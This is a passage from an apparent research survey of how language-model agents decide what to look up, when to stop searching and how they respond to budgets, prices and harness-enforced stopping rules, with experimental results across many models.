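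Sonnet's high rate of trap reads is surprising because it is a larger model than Haiku. When Zhang ran Haiku at Sonnet's higher effort setting, Haiku's rate hardly changed, at 24%. But Sonnet wrote less than half as much per step as Haiku. In most stories where a model sometimes began by reading the trap, its replies were also shorter when it did so. Zhang didn't control how much the models reasoned, so shorter replies are correlated with trap reads but may not cause them.

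### Reminders and reworded rules

Zhang also varied the prompt in ways that left the optimum unchanged. One version added a sentence to the rule saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible. Another put the same reminder under every record, including harmless ones. A third put a note under each record naming what reading that record would lock, and a fourth paraphrased the rule without adding a hint. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model read the trap.

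| Model | Reading only informs | Lock rule | Reminder in the rule | Reminder on every record | Note on what each record locks | Reworded lock rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 27 | 6 | 12 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 81 | 72 |

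The general reminder on every record worked about as well as naming what each record locks. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet could evidently work out the consequences themselves, but did so reliably only when reminded at each record. When a trap story also contained a useful record, they still read the useful one in at least 95% of runs, so the reminder didn't simply make them read less. It is less clear whether the reminder helped because it sat next to each record or because it appeared several times in the prompt.

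Wording mattered as much as the choice of model. Under the original lock rule, the five models' rates ranged from 4% to 72%. Sonnet's rate ranged from 0% to 77% across the five lock-rule prompts, and the paraphrase, which was meant to change nothing, raised it by 21 percentage points. A forecaster couldn't assume that every model is this sensitive, because DeepSeek Flash stayed near the optimum under every wording and no reminder helped GPT-4o-mini.

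These percentages are unlikely to carry over to ordinary office work, because the stories are small and artificial and make the consequences of reading clearer than they would be in most real settings. Claude Opus 5.5 helped write and check the stories, although every solution it produced as a blind reader agreed with the solver. The differences between models and between wordings are too large for these limitations to explain, but the exact rates depend on the prompt.

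### Look-ups that cannot change the decision

Far more often, a look-up is harmless but useless. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing an apartment that doesn't know how the user ranks two preferences. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the assistant has no reason to ask, because the answer wouldn't change its choice.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows how a plausible way of valuing checks can violate this principle. Suppose a program scores a check by how much it would reduce the expected loss from one fixed action. This score leaves out the only way a check can help, which is by letting the agent choose a different action. By Bayes' rule, the possible good and bad results average out exactly, so the score is never positive and the program never checks anything.

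*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether models follow this principle when the rules and costs are explicit. In one scenario, an agent assigns three jobs to a partner of uncertain reliability or pays for a guaranteed backup. Leaving the last job to the partner has an expected loss of 3.18 if the partner did well on the first job and 5.88 if it failed. The backup costs 3.5, so the agent should use the partner after a success and the backup after a failure.

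Without the result of the first job, the agent's best choice for the last job is the backup, which costs 3.5. Knowing the result reduces the expected cost of the last job to 3.27, so the result is worth 0.23. If the backup cost 6 instead, the agent should use the partner for the last job whatever happened on the first, so the result would be worth nothing, even though the agent would still learn something about the partner from it.

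In another 74 scenarios, the agent could pay to test one of two collaborators before someone might replace one of them. Testing was the best first choice in 42 scenarios, and skipping it was best in the other 32. All seven models received the same initial information.

| Model | Unnecessary tests, out of 32 | Tests among these with zero benefit | Best test chosen, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 42 |
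| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 6 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 8 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 12 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 15 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 18 | 38 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all 74 scenarios. The other six models bought 108 unnecessary tests between them, and 61 of these would have had no benefit even if free. Most of the rest had some benefit, but less than their price. In one scenario, all six paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later expected losses by only 0.046.

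The ceiling on the code reviewer's tokens and the separation condition both depended on the premise that agents gather information only when it is worth the resources it takes. The optimum predicts Sol's choices perfectly, but Claude Sonnet 5's choices are easier to predict from its habits. A forecast that Sonnet always tests something would be right in at least 67 of the 74 scenarios, compared with at most 43 for a forecast that it tests only when a test is worthwhile.

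Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 107 were of the collaborator who would stay unchanged. Testing that collaborator is sensible because the result remains valid later, but the models didn't check whether the test was worth running. A forecaster who knew that a model tests too much could therefore still predict which test it would choose.

The same models sometimes passed up valuable information when it came as a by-product of ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent could use one adviser's shipping route or reserve two advisers' routes. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 against 1.860. But by using one route, the agent would learn whether that adviser was right, while by reserving both it would learn only that at least one was. Over three rounds, starting with a single route had an expected cost of 8.68, against 9.28 for starting with both.

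Sonnet reserved both. Chu and Huang matched seven scenarios of this type with seven that offered an explicit audit. Sonnet made the same kind of mistake in all seven of the first set but bought the right audit in all seven of the second. The two sets differ in the timing of feedback and the available actions, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap. But a forecaster who assumed that Sonnet always chooses to get more information would have been wrong about every scenario in the first set.

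Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so their counts don't show how often a model would repeat a choice. Zhang points to similar evidence in *Not All Information Is Worth Asking For*, by Lee and colleagues (2026), who find that language models spend resources on checks that cannot change their decision.

### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

In the scenarios about collaborators, a model had to calculate whether a test was worth buying. Some of the choices in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) were much simpler. Seven open models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could give its own answer or accept an expert's. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting the expert could bring a fixed deduction from the score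 and a further deduction for waiting.

Let z be the model's chance of being right by itself, a the expert's accuracy, c the fixed fee and w the waiting charge. To maximise its expected score, the model should consult the expert when

z < a − c − w.

You et al. estimated z from the probabilities that the model gave to each answer when no expert was available. At a waiting charge of 1.5 points, however, this estimate is unnecessary. The best rate of consultation is zero whatever those probabilities are, because even a correct expert answer leaves the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own leaves it with 0.

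The seven models consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions at this charge. At smaller waiting charges, an increase from 0 to 0.1 points should have reduced consultation by 10 to 16 percentage points, but it increased consultation by 12 to 14 points in four of the models. With no charges, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

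The assumption that an agent counts a price stated in the prompt as part of its payoff fails here, so a developer could not rely on a stated price per consultation to discourage these models from consulting. Which model was used predicted the consultation rate much better than the optimum did. Within each model, confidence also helped predict when it would consult. When consulting involved no waiting, the models consulted on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, compared with 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most confident about.

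The models had difficulty mostly with combining the numbers into a decision. When You and colleagues gave them the two accuracies and the charge, the models chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Supplying the two expected scores directly raised this to between 83% and 99.7%. The models could read the numbers, since in a separate task they identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time.

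Wording also changed how often the models consulted the expert. With no points at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised consultation by 0.7 to 23 percentage points in five of the seven models, even though a zero-second wait gave them no reason to ask more often. Replacing a penalty for waiting with an equal fixed penalty also changed some models' choices, although both lower the score by the same amount.

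These results come from models that had to choose immediately, with their reasoning mode switched off, so they may not tell us much about agents that think before each call. Consulting the expert also meant accepting its answer, which is closer to delegating a question than to reading a file. But the problem extends beyond the seven small models. You et al. also compared 46 models from nine developers, including some available only through their developers' services. At the highest waiting charge, 16 of them clearly consulted the expert on more than half of the questions.

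### Useful questions and their look-alikes

In the experiments described so far, the agent chose from a short list. In practice, users often leave out facts that the agent must think to ask about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, test this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records but answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't collect everything by asking whether there are any other constraints.

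A solver calculates how much each hidden fact matters. Let S be the other hidden facts that the agent already knows, and h the fact in question. The fact's regret is

Δ(h | S) = min over plans x of max{ loss of x without h, loss of x with h }.

A plan's loss is 1 if the agent can't carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. The formula therefore finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss for an agent that doesn't know whether h holds, and the regret is that loss. It differs from the value of information, which is an average. But if the regret is zero, the same plan is best whether or not h holds, so asking about h has no value, whatever probabilities the agent assigns.

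A change that lowers the best possible profit can still have zero regret if it doesn't alter the best decision. In a task about blending candy, a rise in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent would lose that money whether or not it asked about the price. A rise in the price of maltose changes the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

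The value of a question can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, one hidden fact is that one vehicle has to return early. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has the opposite pattern, with a regret of zero for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. An analyst therefore can't rank the questions once and expect the ranking to hold throughout the conversation.

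To test whether agents can tell which facts matter, Tang and colleagues paired many useful facts with twins, which have the same form but don't affect the best plan. For example, two vehicles might each return early, but only one of those returns changes the best plan. Before submitting its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol queried 39% of the useful facts and 27% of the twins. The figures were 36% and 31% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 36% and 29% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing.

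These tasks test whether an agent can rank possible look-ups by their value for its decision. The optimum was only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions an agent would ask. How many it asked depended largely on the model, with averages ranging from 0.6 to 8.2 per task. On 17 of the largest tasks, the agents' slight preference for useful facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task there and covered 24% of the useful facts and 21% of the twins.

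As a result, the agents made worse plans. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks, although the model produced nearly optimal plans when it had all the facts from the start. Tang and colleagues ran each task once per model, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

Counting which facts an agent asked about doesn't show the order in which it asked. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* proposes studying order too, using logic problems whose constraints determine which variables a model needs to query and when it should stop and answer.

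### Names, descriptions and position

Before an agent reads a file, it may know only the file's name, a short description and its place in a list. The clearest evidence about names comes from *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). The models saw a list of seven card names, including "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and picked up to two, three or four cards to open before seeing the text of any. They then chose between a safe option and a gamble.

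When the limit was three or four cards, each of the six models opened "Worst case" in 90% to 100% of runs. Random choice would have opened it in 43% of runs with three cards and 57% with four. The second most frequently opened card was "Reliability" for every model except Llama 4 Maverick, for which it was "Benefits". The cards were in random order, so position can't explain these preferences.

A forecaster who knew only the card names could have predicted much of what the models read. But the names also described the contents accurately, so the models may have selected cards for information about the worst case and not just responded to the words. Putting misleading names on the cards would separate these explanations. The experiment also can't show whether the models chose well, because neither option was correct and nobody computed a best set of cards. The models were older and answered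 without reasoning.

A warning in a record's description can attract an agent to that record. When Zhang added notes naming what each record would lock, GPT-4o-mini read the trap in 81% of runs instead of 72%. Zhang suggests that putting a reminder in each tool's description might work better than stating it once in the general instructions, but didn't test this. Zhang also cites a tool-calling benchmark by Kovalenko and Redchych, in which hints about a function's effects had no measurable influence when they appeared in the function's documentation.

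The evidence on position is weaker because most of these experiments are designed to cancel its effect instead of measuring it. Zhang rotated the records so that the trap appeared equally often in each place. In the main experiment by You and colleagues, consulting the expert was always option 5, after the four answers, so some models may have favoured the last option. A follow-up with science questions rotated the labels. At the highest waiting charge, Gemma-4-E4B-it consulted the expert on only 12% of those questions, compared with 56% in the main experiment, but Qwen3-4B still did so on 58%. Because the follow-up also used different questions, the fall in Gemma's rate can't be attributed to the labels alone.

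### Differences between models

In the experiments with a computed optimum, models fell short of it by different amounts. Models may also disagree about what is worth reading when there is no single right answer. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave 11 open models the same 142 short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. They scored each pairing of argument and topic by the model's probability of answering "Yes", which gave 10,082 scores per model.

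The models usually agreed when an argument clearly belonged to a topic. For the topic of adopting a multi-party system, every model gave a score of at least 0.84 to an argument that such a system could make it harder to pass policies. For the topic of opposing collectivism, Llama and Gemma models gave the same argument scores of up to 1.00, while all three Qwen models gave it scores close to zero.

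Across all arguments and topics, most correlations between pairs of models' scores were between 0.2 and 0.6. Models from the same developer weren't reliably more alike. The Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.25, while the largest Llama model and a mid-sized Mistral model correlated at 0.60. Each model's scores correlated only weakly, at 0.14 to 0.34, with how closely an argument's meaning matched the topic.

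This tests whether one model's choices can be used to predict another's. The scores came from judging each argument separately, without a budget, so they don't show which items the models would pick if they could read only a few. But they make it risky to apply a forecast for one model to another, even to a different size of the same model. A developer who replaces the model in a working agent may need to measure again which items the agent reads, even if the documents, prices and task stay the same.

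## Experiments on budgets and stopping

A forecast of how much an agent will read depends on why the agent stops. It may have found what it needs, given up on its source, or run out of budget. If it usually runs out of budget, the size of the budget is enough to predict the number of look-ups, without a model of how the agent searches. Otherwise, the number depends on what the agent finds and how it reacts.

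### A search tool that stops working

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) controlled whether searching was useful. Their agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a standard set in which each question needs facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. An agent could search a collection of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish by giving an answer. It had a budget of eight actions, including the answer.

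When the tool failed, the agent received a paragraph from the collection for a different question. In one version of the task the tool failed throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, began to fail at the third result, or never failed. An agent would therefore do badly in some versions if it gave up at the first bad result, and in others if it never gave up.

The researchers separately recorded how the agent rated each result, its estimated chances of success, and what it did. After each result, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the run. In another copy, they asked how likely the agent was to succeed if it kept searching and if it answered at once.

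Every model with recorded judgments labelled a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most did not label everything useless. Four models labelled a paragraph with the needed facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when it first appeared, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. But Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, labelled 89% of real results useless.

The agents rarely acted on these judgments. When the tool failed throughout, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions after judging five results in a row useless. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered one question out of more than 280, Qwen2.5-7B answered 3 of 122, and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. On the other questions, these five agents nearly always searched until they ran out of actions. Search-R1 answered 29 of 165.

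Haiku answered 114 of 284 questions correctly when the harness forced it to answer after the fifth useless result. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would have been right 15% to 17% of the time if they had answered at that point. Instead, they made about 2.5 more look-ups and were right at most 7% of the time.

Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but that doesn't explain why the other two smaller models often kept searching when their own stated probabilities favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. These probabilities are self-reports and may not drive the models' choices. Still, a forecaster who knew these probabilities and assumed that the models would act on them would have been wrong about nearly every run.

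### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent that stops more often after five useless results than after one may be responding to the number of steps it has taken rather than to the results. If the tool fails from the start, the number of useless results equals the number of steps, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action would show the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs that have reached the same step. Suppose two runs have each produced five results. In one run, the agent called all five useless. In the other, it called the second result useful and the last three useless. An agent that gives up after five useless results in a row would answer in the first run and keep searching in the second. An agent that goes by the step number, or waits for the deadline, would be equally likely to answer in either. The measure is

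Δ = P(answer | every result so far useless) − P(answer | latest result useless, an earlier one useful),

where both probabilities refer to the same step, and the researchers pool the comparison over decisions after three to six results.

For the four open models without special instructions, Δ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02, meaning they were slightly less likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless results. That could be sensible, because an agent that found something useful earlier has more to base an answer on. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from that of the current useless run. Each further useless result lowered the smaller models' estimated probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. When the harness forced an answer after five useless results, the same estimate was an increase of 15 to 17 points.

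The pattern held on a fact-checking task and on 300 new questions, for which the researchers had named Δ in advance as their main measure. It was weaker when the failures were harder to spot. When the tool returned paragraphs on the right topic that didn't contain the answer, the four open models answered after five useless results on 2% to 23% of questions.

### Waiting for the deadline

The basic instructions didn't mention that the agent was limited to eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so an agent might have kept searching because it didn't know its actions would run out. In another condition, the prompt gave both facts, displayed a countdown and allowed the agent to answer from memory. The smaller models now usually answered, but when the tool never worked, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last permitted action. Zhang and colleagues then doubled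 the budget.

| Model, with the budget stated | Median answering action (8 / 16 allowed) | Average look-ups (8 / 16 allowed) | Correct answers (8 / 16 allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 16 | 6.8 / 13.4 | 9% / 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 / 16 | 7.0 / 14.4 | 6% / 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 / 16 | 5.8 / 12.0 | 20% / 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 / 7 | 4.6 / 6.7 | 33% / 35% |

The smaller models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made roughly twice as many look-ups, but they didn't get more questions right. Qwen3-32B answered only one step later.

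Success rates alone would not have shown what these models were doing. Over all six versions of the task, Llama-3.1-8B got 31% of questions right with the budget stated and 33% under the enforced rule, while Qwen3-8B got 46% and 47%. An example with three imaginary agents shows how such different rules can lead to similar scores. It compares the action at which each agent would answer.

| Stopping rule | Tool never works, 8 actions | Tool never works, 16 actions | Only the first result is useful, 8 actions |
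|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at the sixth action | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer at the last action | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Answer after five useless results in a row | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If the tool never works, all three agents have to answer from memory, so they get about the same number of questions right. Doubling the cap identifies the agent that waits for the deadline, because only that agent then answers later. To tell the other two apart, the analyst needs runs in which an earlier result was useful, which is why Zhang and colleagues compare runs at the same step.

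Raising the cap can also show whether an agent would give up later. With a cap of eight actions, an agent that gives up after ten useless results looks the same as one that never gives up. When the prompt didn't mention a budget and the harness allowed sixteen actions, Llama-3.1-8B still averaged 15.6 look-ups with the broken tool, and Qwen3-8B averaged 15.5.

If the only limit is a cap on actions, it isn't a mistake for the agent to wait for the deadline, since unused actions are worth nothing and the tool might start working again. Penalizing each look-up therefore tests whether the agent is waiting because it loses nothing by doing so.

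### Prices and other instructions

In the price condition, the prompt also stated that each look-up would deduct 0.05 points and a correct answer would earn 1. Two extra look-ups are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points. When the tool never worked, the smaller models still gave 53% to 86% of their answers at the last action. Their scores after deductions were about the same as with the budget alone. You et al. found a similar lack of response to stated charges when models could consult an expert.

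Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted much more strongly. When the prompt stated the price, it answered 98.5% of the questions for which the tool never worked, at a median of the seventh action. Without instructions, it had almost always run out of actions on these questions. Over all six versions, it got 66% of questions right with the price stated, compared with 52% on the same questions without instructions. But at the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures than after a shorter one. The price prompt also stated the budget, and the researchers didn't run Haiku with the budget alone, so stating the budget could account for the whole change.

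Instructing the agent in the prompt to answer from memory after five useless results in a row worked only partly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule to some extent, with Δ at +0.09 and +0.08, compared with +0.37 and +0.33 when the harness enforced it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of what they had found. The smaller models' stopping still didn't follow the results when the harness displayed the number of useless results so far at every step, so they weren't just losing count.

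Prices can influence which tools an agent picks even when the agent still goes over budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* tests this on 765 tasks. For each task, the agent had a budget of 50 and a choice of 20 tools, with prices drawn at random between 5 and 50 per call. A run that exceeded the budget counted as a failure.

When the prompt contained no prices, GPT-4.1 mini paid 28.2 per call on average and GPT-5 nano paid 27.8, close to the 27.5 that random choice would give. With prices and a running total in the prompt, these averages fell to 24.2 and 20.1. The models also spent much less in total, but GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded the budget on 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%. A forecaster could use the price list to predict that these agents would choose cheaper tools more often, but couldn't assume they would stay within a stated budget.

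### Larger models and a partial exception

When Qwen3-32B stops seems to depend on neither the budget nor the evidence it has found. With the budget stated, it usually answered around the sixth action. At any given step, it was as likely to answer if it had already found a useful result as if all its results had been useless (Δ = 0.00). Its stopping step was therefore fairly easy to predict from its past runs, but not from the budget.

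Letting the model reason at length before each action made it stop sooner but did not make it more responsive to the evidence. With no budget stated, it answered 97% of the questions for which the tool never worked, compared with 11% without the lengthy reasoning. But when the tool would start working after two failures, the model still answered 47% of questions before receiving any real result.

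Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping depended partly on the evidence without instructions. Zhang and colleagues hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared stopping when a tool failed from the start with stopping when it failed from the third result onwards. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start (95% confidence interval 5 to 18 points). For Haiku, the difference was −2 points.

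With a tool that never worked, Sonnet answered 69 of 100 questions, so a forecast that it would run out of actions would usually have been wrong. But Sonnet didn't reliably give up. On 65 of the 100 questions, a separate run under the enforced rule reached five useless results in a row, and without the rule Sonnet ran out of actions on 29 of those 65. The sample was small, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. They used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol to label data but didn't test them as agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether stronger models respond to the evidence more consistently.

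### One budget for many questions

An agent that handles many tasks has to decide which ones are worth a search. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues on describing people and things, the share of questions on which a model searched the web had little relation to the share on which searching helped.

| Model | Questions searched | Questions on which a search improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 61% |
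| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 95% | 60% |
| Gemma3-27B | 92% | 59% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 100% | 57% |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 39% |

A model that searches about the right number of times may still search on the wrong questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.80, while a policy given hindsight about which searches would help scored 0.88. A model's search rate on one task also may not predict its rate on another. Mistral never searched when describing people and things, but searched on 44% of a set of users' factual questions and 80% of the questions in a standard tool-use test.

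Wu and colleagues then gave the models a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and varied the price of a search from $0 to $10,000. A model could afford all 500 searches at $20 each, 200 at $50, and one at $10,000. Money left over had no value, so the price only set a cap on the number of searches, which models were able to exceed. In the implicit version, the prompt gave the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, and the model had to work out how many it had left. In the explicit version, the prompt also stated that number.

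In the explicit version, most of the open models searched less as the price rose, but they still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama and Mistral reacted only weakly to the price, and Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even when a search cost more than $50. In the implicit version, none of the models controlled how much they searched.

The models were also poor at choosing where to use a small budget. When allowed very few searches, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama and Mistral sometimes picked the single question that would benefit most. With more searches, their choices matched the best ranking much less closely.

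An enforced cap can make the choices of a model that searches often easier to predict. If Qwen3-30B-IT searches on 95% of questions and the harness blocks every search after the 100th, it will search on nearly all of the first 105 questions and none of the rest. A forecaster would need only the order of the questions and the model's usual search rate. Spending the budget on the earliest questions is also a poor use of it. When Wu and colleagues counted only the model's first 100 searches, its score was 0.71, compared with 0.68 with no searches and 0.82 without a cap.

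### What a cap alone predicts

The simplest forecast is that an agent will make every look-up it can. This would have been nearly right in Chandramouli and Gernand's card experiment, where the models opened almost every card the limit allowed. The experiment with the broken search tool is a harder test because the agents could stop at any point, and searching was more useful in some versions than in others. The table gives the average number of look-ups per question.

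| Model | Tool never works, 8 actions | Tool never works, 16 actions | All six versions, 8 actions | All six versions, 8 actions, budget stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | not run | 4.8 | 3.6 |

When the tool never works and the prompt doesn't mention a budget, the cap predicts the number of look-ups almost exactly for three of these models. It doesn't for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered about half of the questions, usually after a single useless result, and continued towards the cap on most of the others. Few of its runs were therefore close to its average of 3.9 look-ups.

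The cap predicts the number of look-ups much less well when the tool sometimes works, because the agent may find the answer and stop. Averaged over all six versions, Qwen3-8B made 4.8 look-ups out of a possible 8. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the cap and whether the source is likely to contain the answer. Stating the budget reduced the number of look-ups for three of the models but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B, because it made that model less likely to answer too early.

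Even where the cap predicts the number of look-ups, it doesn't predict which source the agent will use. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a backup search tool that always worked and described it as slower and more expensive. When the main tool never worked, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. All four models had the same cap and the same description of the backup.

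### Rules that the harness enforces

A developer who can't predict when an agent will stop searching can use the harness to force it to stop. Under the enforced rule in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the harness removed the search and look-up actions once the agent had said that five results in a row were useless. With a tool that never worked, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models then answered at a median of the sixth action, whether the cap was eight or sixteen actions. Qwen2.5-7B still answered at a median of the second action, because it often stopped before the rule could apply. This kind of rule only limits how long an agent can continue, so it makes stopping predictable only for agents that would otherwise go on too long.

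The rule raised the share of correct answers by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. But its threshold suited the experiment, in which a failing tool either recovered after at most three failures or never recovered. When the researchers made the tool recover after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20%, because it forced the model to answer just before the tool started working.

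The harness may not need the agent to judge the results. Zhang and colleagues also tried a detector that marked a result as useless if its first 400 characters contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words. On the HotpotQA questions, this worked about as well as the agent's judgments. If the harness uses such a detector, anyone with the text of the results can work out when it will end the search, without a model of the agent. But the agent still writes the queries that produce those results.

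*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* takes nearly the opposite approach and has the harness forecast the agent's search in order to control it. Before allowing a call, the planner, INTENT, lets the agent continue with simulated tool results in which every call succeeds. It then adds up the prices of the simulated calls. Because real calls sometimes fail and agents tend to retry them, it divides each price by the estimated chance of success, so a tool that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan.

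With this planner, neither model exceeded its budget. GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% when it only had the prices in its prompt, and GPT-5 nano solved 76.0% instead of 48.5%. Simpler enforcement, such as a quota of calls for each tool, also prevented all overspending, but the models solved fewer tasks. Enforcing a spending limit therefore doesn't require a model of the search, but the extra success came from a harness that had such a model, which it obtained by running the agent.

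A harness can limit an agent's choices before a run instead of intervening during it. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tools an agent should receive from a list ranked by relevance. The ranking alone can't determine this when some tools use more of the budget than others. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to the expected value of the result and uses 4 units of budget, while another adds 0.4 and uses 1. If each unit used subtracts 0.2 from the value, the first tool subtracts 0.8 and isn't worth including, while the second subtracts only 0.2 and is. If the first tool ranks higher, no cut-off based only on relevance can exclude it and keep the second.

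Judging tools one at a time also fails when a task needs several together, as it did for the code reviewer's two files. Feng and colleagues therefore train a small classifier to estimate whether the list up to the current point is better than any longer list. They tested it on customer-service tasks for an online shop, where the best list length varied from three to seven tools.

In live runs, the classifier gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven tools for reading records. The agent completed 67% of the tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, but the difference could be due to chance. A forecaster can use the shorter list to rule out some look-ups before the run begins, but can't tell from it which of the remaining tools the agent will call, or how often.

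The budget-aware tree search of Li and colleagues prescribes more of the procedure. The harness keeps several unfinished lines of inquiry open and asks the model to score each one according to how much progress it has made. At each step, it picks one to extend, with probability proportional to

V^(1/r),

where V is the score and r is the fraction of the budget left, taking whichever of tokens and tool calls is scarcer. Suppose two lines of inquiry have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, the harness extends the better one with probability 0.67. The probability rises to 0.80 with half the budget left and 0.97 with a fifth left. The choice of what to pursue therefore becomes more predictable as the budget runs down.

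The harness also determines when the search ends. It generally keeps searching until the tokens or tool calls run out, even if it already has an answer, and then returns the answer with the best score. If it has no answer by then, it makes the model produce one from the most promising unfinished line of search. The number of tool calls will usually equal the cap unless the tokens run out first.

With this procedure and five tool calls, the open model GPT-OSS-20B answered an average of 33.8% of questions correctly across four sets. With twenty calls, it answered 33.4% correctly when the harness instead ran independent attempts until the budget ran out and took a majority vote. Both procedures are designed to use up their budgets, so a cap predicts the number of calls about equally well for each. To predict what the tree search will look up next, a forecaster also needs the scores and the text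 of the next query, both of which the model produces.

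## Experiments on whether agents act on what they have read

Obedience requires each action an agent takes after it stops reading to be a best choice, given what can be inferred from the agent having chosen it. An experimenter who also records what the agent read can apply a stricter test by checking whether the action was a best choice given everything the agent had read.

An agent can fail the stricter test because its belief about the state is wrong, because it takes the wrong action given that belief, or because its objective differs from the one the analyst assumed. In the table, the code reviewer always reads the test log, so it should approve a change after a pass and reject it after a failure. The last column applies the obedience condition with the owner's payoffs. Under those payoffs, the condition allows the reviewer to approve faulty changes at up to half the rate at which it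 approves safe ones.

| Reviewer's mistake | Approves safe / faulty | Consistent with obedience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 20% | Yes |
| Believes a pass means only a 70% chance that the change is safe | 0% / 0% | Yes |
| Believes a failure still leaves an 80% chance that it is safe | 100% / 100% | No |
| Has the right belief but rejects half of the passes | 40% / 10% | Yes |
| Has the right belief but approves half of the failures | 90% / 60% | No |
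| Counts a faulty approval as a loss of 10 | 0% / 0% | Yes |
| Counts a faulty approval as a loss of 0.25 | 100% / 100% | No |

An outside observer who records only states and actions misses every mistake that leads to extra rejections. A reviewer that has read nothing should reject, so reviewers that make these mistakes look as if they had learned less. The observer can detect mistakes that lead to extra approvals, but can't tell what caused them.

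### Useful findings left unused

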